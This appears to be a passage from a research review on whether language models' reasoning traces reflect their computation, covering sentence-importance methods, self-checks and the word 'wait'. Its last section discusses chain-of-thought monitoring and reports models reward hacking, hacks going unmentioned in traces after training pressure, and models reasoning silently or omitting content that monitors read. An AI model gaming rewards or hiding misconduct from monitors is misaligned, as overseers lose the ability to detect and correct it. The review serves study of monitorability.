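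In one example, a distilled R1 model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forced answering misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the proposed calculation.

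The two methods also disagreed in general. Forced answering gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more to plans and expressions of uncertainty. On these problems, planning sentences such as "I'll find the total first" often determined how the trace continued, even though they contain no results and could look like mere conventions.

The main results come from only 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because a single sentence has the best chance of changing the outcome there. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about easy questions or about text that follows a settled answer, where performative reasoning is most likely.

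Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that the content of a removed sentence often reappears later in the trace. In the cinema trace, a model that didn't write "Wait, that looks too small" might notice the error two sentences later. The answer would stay the same, and the doubt would appear to have had no effect. To correct for this, the study compares only with traces in which the content never returns.

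A third approach leaves the sentence in place but hides it from the rest of the trace. Transformers take information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but only weakly (average correlation 0.20). Hiding a sentence also creates a situation that never occurs in normal use.

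Lee and colleagues tested whether these masking scores match the links in their ReasoningFlow graphs. The scores matched the links better than chance, but hardly better than a rule that links each step to the nearest ones. Lee and colleagues also examined 30 of the strongest dependencies missing from these graphs. Only 23% were labelling errors, and in the rest, the two steps had no direct connection in the text.

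This could mean that a trace's logical structure is a poor guide to the computation behind it. But masking measures any change in the predicted words, including changes in phrasing, which probably depend a lot on the sentences just before. The mismatch may therefore be due as much to the method as to the model. Lee and colleagues ran the test on only two models, one of them a reasoning model.

Corrupting the steps in a finished trace can give misleading results if the closing statement of the answer is left intact, because the model may just repeat that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models gave priority to such statements, even though fewer than 5% of the correct answers had been available after the first step. The steps mattered while the model was writing them, but a test on the completed trace could make them seem unnecessary.

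### Errors that never reach the answer

Mistakes in a trace provide a natural version of the corruption test. For each wrong step, Lee and colleagues used their graphs to check whether any conclusion depended on it. On average across three reasoning models and two sets of problems, 79.6% of errors did not feed into any final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

The wrong total of 158 in the cinema trace belongs to the largest group, because the model replaces it before subtracting the broken seats. Lee and colleagues read 30 of the unused errors and found that the model had abandoned the approach in 12 cases, corrected the error in 10 and rejected an assumption in 3. Another 2 were irrelevant facts, and 3 were labelling mistakes. Most unused errors were therefore by-products of a search rather than performative steps, and a failed attempt can be useful if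 it leads the model to try something else.

The 6.0% are more troubling because their traces include a wrong step as a reason for a right answer. Some of these answers may have come from computation that the trace doesn't describe. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to be right by accident, since an error may be too small to change which option looks best. The error labels are also imperfect. People checked 153 steps that a language model had marked as wrong and found that about 20% were not errors.

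### Do rewards for answers make models use their traces?

Training with an outcome reward might make models rely more on their traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. Causal importance is a form of forced answering. They cut the trace after each token $k$ and recorded $p_k$, the probability the model gave to its own final answer. They then compared each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens:

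$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here between two yes-or-no distributions. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the trace, causal importance is 0. If the probability is 20% for the first half and 90% for the second, the divergence is about 0.40 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so causal importance is 0.20.

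The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can follow the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from each trace and had GPT-4o-mini answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A trace can pass this test while leaving out steps, but one that fails is probably too vague to follow.

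When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with an outcome reward on 40 types of puzzle, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on puzzles where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On a puzzle about rearranging a grid of numbers, the trained model wrote vague plans and restated the instructions without showing any intermediate grids.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn some puzzles without reasoning in writing, so they trained it again to answer directly. This version was about as accurate as the one that wrote traces on puzzles where both measures had ended up low, but on the others it was 18 points less accurate on average. Like the MMLU results, this suggests that models use their traces mainly when they need them.

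Yu and colleagues also chose eight puzzles on which both measures were near zero and first trained the model on 64 traces that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. After the same reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, and with enough examples accuracy improved too. Both measures also rose when either was added to the reward, without an appreciable loss of accuracy. Whether a trace contributes to the answer therefore depends partly on the model's writing habits when reinforcement learning begins, as the functional-convention explanation predicts.

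These models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and hadn't learned to write long traces beforehand, so the results may not carry over to models such as R1, which developers train on harder problems. But they do show that an outcome reward can improve a model's answers while its traces become less informative.

### Is the text after a settled answer idle?

Models often keep writing long after they first reach their answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after a trial answer first matched the final one. But the first match may be a lucky guess, and the model may change its answer before returning to it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) instead tracks how the predicted answer switches during the trace and counts the tokens that follow the decision.

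The rest of a trace may be useful even when the answer stays the same, because the model may still be checking it. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and checking corrects 60% of its mistakes without ever spoiling a right answer. Checking then changes the answer in only 6% of traces, but it raises accuracy from 90% to 96%. To find out whether checks are worthwhile, researchers have to compare accuracy with and without them over many questions.

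Boppana and colleagues made such a comparison by stopping R1's MMLU traces as soon as their probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97%. So even on questions where the text and activations advanced together, much of the text made little difference to accuracy, though the 3% loss shows that some of it mattered. In one MMLU trace, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fit an older version of the programming language Python. R1 then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer.

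Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, directly examined checks in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. For 43% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, the model would already have given the right answer if forced to answer just before the paragraph. 97% of those paragraphs left the answer unchanged. Vitenko then adjusted the model's activations at paragraph breaks to make it continue the solution instead of expressing doubt. On school-level word problems, this shortened its output by 46% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models of every size tested.

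The adjustment suppressed doubts throughout most of the trace, including before the model had an answer, so the loss can't all come from missing final checks. Still, the result suggests that the same habit can do almost nothing on easy problems and be valuable on hard ones. It is difficult to tell in advance which checks will be useful. A probe could predict fairly well when a check was about to turn a wrong answer into a right one, but Vitenko's two attempts to spare the useful checks gave no better balance between length and accuracy than suppressing all checks.

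## Do "wait" and "aha" mark real changes of mind?

Some uses of "wait" and "aha" mark real changes of mind, but most don't. A model is more likely to write "wait" after a mistake than after a correct step. But the check that follows usually confirms what the model had already written.

"Wait" and "aha" became the best-known feature of reasoning traces after DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero stopped to re-evaluate its work. To test whether such a moment is a real change of mind, researchers first have to decide what would need to change, and there are three main candidates.

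| What changes | How it could look in the cinema problem | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, or a result on the way to it | The total goes from 158 to 168 | Compare the results before and after |
| Internal confidence | The activations stop favouring 149 seats and start favouring 159 | Read the activations with a probe |
| The method | The model gives up on multiplying and adds 12 fourteen times | Have a person or another model read the trace |

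A model can change its answer without changing its method, as when "Wait, that looks too small" leads to a new total calculated the same way. A check that changes nothing isn't a change of mind, though it may still be worth making, like going back to see whether you locked the door.

### Does "wait" respond to mistakes?

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested this by planting mistakes. For each problem, they prepared some correct opening steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had a model continue each and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. They used OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from every stage of its training, so they could compare the base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning.

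| Model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

To separate sensitivity from a general readiness to write the word, they used two measures from signal detection theory, which grew out of engineers' work on radar and which psychologists later used to study how well people notice faint signals:

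$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

$H$ is the rate of "wait" after errors, $F$ is the rate after correct steps, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. If the two rates were equal, $d'$ would be 0. Training raised $d'$ from 0.77 to 1.29, so "wait" became a better indicator of errors. But $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model also wrote "wait" more readily in general. Kou and colleagues had predicted that training would weaken the link between "wait" and errors, but training strengthened it.

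When errors are rare, "wait" can follow most wrong steps and still appear mostly after correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error. At the trained model's rates, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones. A step followed by "wait" would then have a 24% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for steps in general. The word would therefore be some evidence of an error, even though about three quarters of its uses would be false alarms.

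Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary traces, where the mistakes are the model's own. Their ReasoningFlow graphs record whether the model approves of an earlier step, doubts it or rejects it when reflecting on it. Across three reasoning models, on mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps the models approved were correct, compared with 66.2% of those they doubted and 45.6% of those they rejected. In debates, models also tended to express doubt about their weaker arguments. A model's judgement of its own steps is therefore informative, but almost half of the steps the models rejected were correct.

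When a model explicitly corrects a step, rather than just expressing doubt, the replacement is more likely to be correct than the original. Lee and colleagues found that 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of their replacements. They also found that 20% of the replacements contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. Oddly, Gemini judged most of the original steps to be correct, so either the models often corrected steps that weren't wrong, or Gemini missed many of the errors.

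### Does written doubt go with internal doubt?

Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's text with its internal confidence, which they measured with a probe. They had Gemini mark three kinds of inflection point in the model's answers to MMLU exam questions: backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations. They then separated the 215 traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout from the other 307.

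| Inflection points per 100 steps | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear, and write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" where internal confidence shifts a lot. The table supports a weaker claim, because inflection points were only a little more than twice as common in the less confident traces, and a model that seemed sure of its answer throughout still wrote one about every 50 steps. The comparison is also between different questions. A hard question could make a model both less confident and more inclined to write "wait", even if no particular "wait" had anything to do with a change in confidence.

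A closer test is whether written doubt and shifts in confidence happen at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence within ten steps of an inflection point. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, as if the model changed first and wrote about it later. This didn't hold for R1 on the harder GPQA questions. For gpt-oss, inflection points tended to come before the jumps, as if writing down the doubt helped to cause the change. The results also varied a lot with the window and jump sizes used. Written doubt is therefore informative about the response as a whole, but nobody has shown that it reliably marks the step at which the model's confidence changed.

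### What happens after the first answer?

A model often reaches an answer, writes "wait, let me double-check" and continues for pages. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this achieves, using 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked the places where a trace reached a possible answer, and people who checked 426 of these places agreed with 94%. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next one in the same trace.

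After a model's first answer, more than 90% of its reflections reached the same answer again, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The low rate of corrections is partly unavoidable, because a check can't correct an answer that is already right. But this doesn't explain the cases where models repeated wrong answers, because those answers contained errors that the models missed.

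Kang and colleagues' method also leaves out everything before the first answer, which is where most checking takes place. In the cinema trace, they wouldn't count "Wait, that looks too small" as a reflection, because the model hasn't yet proposed a number of seats. In ReasoningFlow, models checked a step soon after writing it 19.1 times per trace on average, and checked a final answer only 6.1 times. This largely reconciles the two studies, because early corrections of single steps often improve them, while later checks of the whole answer mostly repeat it.

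*Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single trace, between uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the probability the model gives the answer. The earlier ones tend to introduce alternatives, and the later ones tend to introduce checks. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a trace in which a small Qwen model writes "wait" 17 times. Two early ones helped the model interpret the problem, but the twelfth reopened a step the model had already confirmed and led to about 700 tokens of fruitless work.

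Models learn a lot from traces full of late checks, which is surprising if those checks rarely correct anything. Kang and colleagues cut off successful traces at each answer from the first to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six answers scored an average of 4.05 percentage points higher than models trained on traces with one. But 3.75 points of this gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better corrections.

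Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with several attempts shows the student model several routes to the same solution. Text that looks like self-correction may therefore be useful mainly as a set of worked examples. Training on the longer traces helped even though they covered only about half as many problems as the shorter ones.

### Can a model ignore its own check?

A check might also be written out correctly and have no effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, looked for this in eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a trace, forced the model to answer at that point, and measured how far the probability of its original final answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's "true-thinking score"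 is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

One example is the check near the end of the cinema trace, "Adding the 9 back gives 168, so that works." With the earlier steps intact, the model will probably answer 159 whatever the check contains, so the first effect is close to 0. If someone changes the earlier numbers to point to 162, the model might answer 159 with a probability of 35% when the check is correct and 5% when it isn't. The second effect would then be 0.30 and the score 0.15. If the model doesn't use the check, both effects are 0. The second condition matters because a check is only needed when there is a mistake.

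Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron's traces and had it answer from the rest, accuracy hardly fell.

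They also collected cases in which the altered steps misled a model, which then failed to use a correct check later in its own text. When they added a steering vector to the model's activations at the check, it gave the right answer in up to 51% of these cases.

This is the best evidence that a written check can have no effect on the answer, but it covers less than the title suggests. The altered traces contradict themselves in a way that normal traces rarely do, so a model that fails to follow the check may be confused by the contradiction rather than in the habit of writing checks it doesn't use. The score also depends on altering numbers, so it can't test a sentence like "Wait, that looks too small", which contains none. It tests the calculations that follow a "wait" rather than the word itself, which may matter by prompting the model to recalculate. Like other tests based on forced answers,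 it can miss steps that affect what the model writes later.

### When a model changes its method

Changes of method are much rarer than the language of traces suggests. For ReasonOps, Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 passages of backtracking from traces on graduate-level science questions. It classified 85.4% as rechecking a single detail, 12.8% as reopening part of the problem and 1.6% as abandoning the current strategy. The figures were almost the same for hypothesising, which includes openings such as "alternatively". A narrow check can still matter, although ReasonOps cites other research that calls backtracking superficial. The "Wait" in the cinema trace rechecks only one multiplication, but the answer would be wrong without that check.

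d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, asked whether the rare changes of approach help. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at different stages. The problems were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. GPT-4o decided which traces contained a change of approach, and found one in 6.31% of them. The researchers also tested GPT-4o itself and DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

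| Model and task | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

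The small Qwen model solved almost none of the Rush Hour puzzles either way. Except on the crosswords, traces with a change of approach were much less accurate. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that such changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a way for models to correct themselves.

Changes of approach can be a sign of difficulty without being harmful. The small Qwen model's attempts that included a change of approach did worse by 18 percentage points overall, but by only about 8 when the researchers compared attempts at the same mathematics problem. Much of the gap therefore arose because models change approach more often on problems they find hard. The remaining gap could have a similar cause, since a model has more reason to change approach when an attempt is going badly. To measure the effect of the change itself, researchers would have to prevent the model from changing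 approach at that point and see whether it did better.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give a strict definition of an "aha moment". Every earlier version of the model must have usually failed the problem and seldom changed approach on it. In the current version, attempts with a change must be right more often than attempts in general:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{change}) - P(\text{correct}) > \delta$$

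Only 1.79% of samples met this standard. But the standard captures a breakthrough during training and excludes the ordinary case in which a model makes a mistake on a problem it can usually solve and then corrects itself.

The models' performance also limits these findings. Training raised the small Qwen model's mathematics score by only four percentage points. The set-up also seems to have suited R1 badly, because R1 scored at most 54% on a set of problems where Venhoff and colleagues recorded 97.5% for a smaller model distilled from it. In a separate analysis in the paper, changes of approach appeared in no more than 0.25% of R1's traces, so the 5.0% is also uncertain.

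Prompting a model to reconsider worked better. The researchers ran each problem again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, regardless of the wording. Still, the result suggests that reconsidering can help these models and that they don't do it at the right times on their own.

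All these results depend on recognising changes of mind in a text, and researchers mostly use language models to do this. Kou and colleagues had a panel of annotators agree on labels for 60 sentences from OLMo-3. By the panel's labels, the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. By one language model's labels for the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second model's figures were close to the panel's. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with people's, but a labeller that is reliable for one model's prose may not be reliable for another's.

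### Easy problems and hard ones

A lot of doubt on an easy problem suggests that the model is going wrong, but on a hard problem it is almost no guide to whether the answer is correct. For ReasonOps, Lee, Queen and Zou compared moves that push a solution forward, such as inferring, with reflective moves, such as backtracking and hypothesising. On easy problems, which more than two thirds of the models solved, forward moves outnumbered reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces but by only 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, which fewer than a third solved, the gap was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

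Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, counting the word "wait" in each identified the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attempts came from different models, so part of even this small advantage may reflect how often each model tends to write "wait".

Two studies appear to disagree about which problems produce more reflection. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that words such as "wait" and "hmm" are more common on harder sets of problems and in wrong answers. Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier sets, but they counted only what happens after the first answer. On an easy problem, that answer comes early and leaves room for repeated checks, while on a hard problem most of the doubt comes before the first answer, so their count missed it.

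We would expect doubt during a difficult search if the problem requires it, but checking an easy answer several times looks more like a habit that training never removed.

### A conventional word in an informative place

Models can use the language of doubt as a matter of style. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by four language models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other human writers. The study separated ordinary markers of uncertainty, such as "may", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but isn't tied to any evidence, such as stock references to a question's complexity. The models' essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice as many as the experts' (0.057) or the other writers' (0.058). The models' rate of ordinary markers was between those of the two human groups.

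These were finished essays with no calculations to doubt, so they show what models have learned to write, not how they use doubt while solving a problem. The models' instructions also told them to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged both kinds of marker. A language model labelled the texts, judging hesitancy from the wording alone, and people did not fully check its labels.

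Models also mostly pick up the word "wait" from text. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word, whereas 13 of 14 models trained on example traces adopted it. OLMo-3 hardly used "wait" after its main training on general text, but began to write it about four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces.

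Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait", then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. So a model can solve problems well without this word, though it may still check its work in other ways.

"Wait" can still be informative. English-speaking children learn to say "ouch" and French-speaking children learn to say "aïe". The choice of word is a convention, but either word is good evidence that something hurts, because people say it much more often when something does, even if actors also say it and some people say it at the slightest bump. Similarly, OLMo-3 learned "wait" from its training text, but after reinforcement learning it wrote the word 2.9 times as often after an error as after correct steps.

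The learned-genre explanation therefore accounts for the wording, but the placement fits a functional convention better. If "wait" were purely a genre habit, it would appear where such words usually appear in other texts, whether or not the preceding step was correct. OLMo-3 partly fits this pattern, since it also wrote "wait" after a quarter of the error-free openings. In the base model the ratio was 2.4, so "wait" was slightly weaker evidence of an error before reinforcement learning than after it.

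## What follows for monitoring models by reading their reasoning?

A model's reasoning trace can reveal misconduct, because models often write down what they are about to do. A trace with nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of good behavior. How much weaker depends on whether the model had to write out its reasoning to do the task, and on how training has changed the way it writes.

Most of this reading is automatic. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's trace, its actions or both and flags anything worrying, so that software can block the action or a person can investigate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is a looser requirement than faithfulness,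 because a trace could leave out most of what determined an answer and still let a monitor predict that the model will cheat.

### The case for reading traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring models by reading their reasoning. Its 41 authors include staff from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

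The argument for monitoring traces starts from the fact that an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Training answers to look helpful and harmless therefore doesn't directly discourage a trace that states a bad intention. A transformer also has to pass any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps through the text it writes, and because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words with roughly their ordinary meaning. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long planning. If all of this is true, a monitor that reads traces should see at least some of that planning.

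Models that exploited a flaw in their tests or manipulated data have often written openly about it, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read traces did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue against treating traces as thinking, might object that the words need not describe the computation. But monitoring only requires that the words predict the model's behavior, which they can do even if they describe the computation poorly.

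The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites Emmons and colleagues as showing that when a task is difficult enough, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal its reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit, and a monitor can use that reasoning as long as the habit lasts. Korbak and colleagues call these cases necessity and propensity, and admit that nobody knows how many of the successes so far were due to each.

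Even on a hard task, a model only has to write what the calculation needs. Suppose a model is balancing a company's accounts and the books are 400 euros short. It has to carry subtotals forward to find the gap, so they will probably appear in its trace. If it then alters an entry to make the books balance, the arithmetic requires the number 400 but not a written reason for the change. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace for a hard task might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

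### What each explanation implies for a monitor

The three explanations of why traces look alike give a monitor different grounds for trust.

| | The problems demand the shape | The models learned a genre | It is a functional convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a monitor can trust | The steps of any task that is too hard to do unwritten | Only that the model knows how such texts usually go | Results that later steps use, mainly on hard tasks |
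| What a familiar shape wrongly suggests | That the model's aims are as sound as its method | That the model did the planning and checking it describes | That a check on an easy task did as much work as one on a hard task |
| What happens if training shifts the genre | Little, unless the model also gets worse at the task | The text changes, but the conduct may not | The wording changes easily, and the useful steps persist for longer |

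If reasoning traces share a structure because solving the problems requires it, a missing step is a warning sign. A model that gives the right answer to a long calculation without showing the intermediate results must have got it another way, perhaps by finding it in a file. Training could hardly remove the steps without making the model worse, and developers would notice the decline.

If traces are only a genre, a model that misbehaves will write much the same plans and checks as one that doesn't. A monitor that has learned what normal traces look like has learned the genre's conventions, so it might pass a harmful trace in the familiar style and flag a harmless one in a new style, such as OpenAI's o3 sometimes produced.

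For a functional convention, monitoring also requires knowing how hard the task is for the model. "Let me check each option" deserves more trust on a graduate-level science question, where DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its activations, than on a question of recall. Even the science questions may be easy for a larger model, in which case a monitor that was reliable for its predecessor would trust the larger model's text too much.

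Bayes' rule shows how little a familiar shape can be worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{good conduct} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{misconduct})}{P(\text{good conduct})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{misconduct})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{good conduct})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 1% of its tasks, and that it writes a tidy check of its work on 90% of those tasks and 95% of the others. Seeing the check lowers the probability of misconduct only from 1% to 0.95%. If the model openly states bad intent on 60% of the tasks with misconduct and 0.1% of the others, seeing such a statement raises the probability from 1% to 86%. Not seeing one lowers it to 0.4%, which is useful but far from proof of good conduct. Statements of bad intent will be similarly strong evidence of misconduct, and their absence weaker evidence of good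 conduct, whenever models rarely state bad intent while behaving well and sometimes misbehave without stating it.

### When training changes the words but not the conduct

In October 2026, Google described a case in which training had caused a mismatch between what a model wrote and what it did. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

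According to the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces during training. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what this would mean for a monitor, suppose the model hacked 100 of every 1,000 attempts at first, hacks then increased by the same 26%, and the model never mentioned a hack it hadn't made.

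| Per 1,000 attempts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Chance that a trace with no mention of a hack belongs to one | 1.2% | 5.0% |

A developer who counted the mentions would think the problem had shrunk, although it had grown by a quarter. A clean trace would also be about four times as likely to conceal a hack as before. Mentioned hacks fall by only 10% in this illustration, much less than the 61% drop in hacking words. Perhaps the model kept mentioning many of its hacks but wrote fewer words about them, or Google's measures track different things.

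This can happen without the model intending to hide anything. If training penalizes attempts that discuss a shortcut, those attempts become less likely. Attempts that take the shortcut without discussing it escape the penalty and become more common, just as a harmless word can spread because it occurs in successful attempts.

The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the trace, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the drop. But a single pair of runs could differ by chance, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

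The result is easiest to explain if mentioning a shortcut is a convention and the model can take one without mentioning it. The result is much weaker evidence against the idea that problems demand certain steps, because the run doesn't show that the model stopped writing anything the hacks required. For a monitor, though, the mention was the most useful part of the trace. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misconduct.

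### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

Recent evidence suggests that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The evidence comes from tests that AISI runs on the most capable models before their release, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

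One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model in the tests, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. If the finding extends to other kinds of task, many tasks that once forced a model to show its reasoning no longer do.

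That condition may well not hold. A mathematics problem has a short answer, but a model that spends days on a programming project has to write code, commands and notes, all of which a monitor can read. Monitoring actions alone may not be enough, however. In AISI's simulated tests, a monitor that saw only actions missed more misconduct by recent models than by earlier ones.

The institute also measured how well models can leave specified content out of their traces when told to. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones, but still struggle to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Following an instruction to omit something is different from deciding to hide it, and the institute gives no figures for how often models decide to hide content in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

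Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, investigated the causes at OpenAI. They studied the same two abilities, solving problems without a trace and controlling the content of a trace, as stand-ins for monitorability. Unwritten reasoning improved with certain changes to the network's design and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens,

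$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. One plausible reason for the link is that human authors skip steps. To predict the next line of a textbook solution, a model has to do some of the missing work internally, and a model that predicts text better is presumably better at this work.

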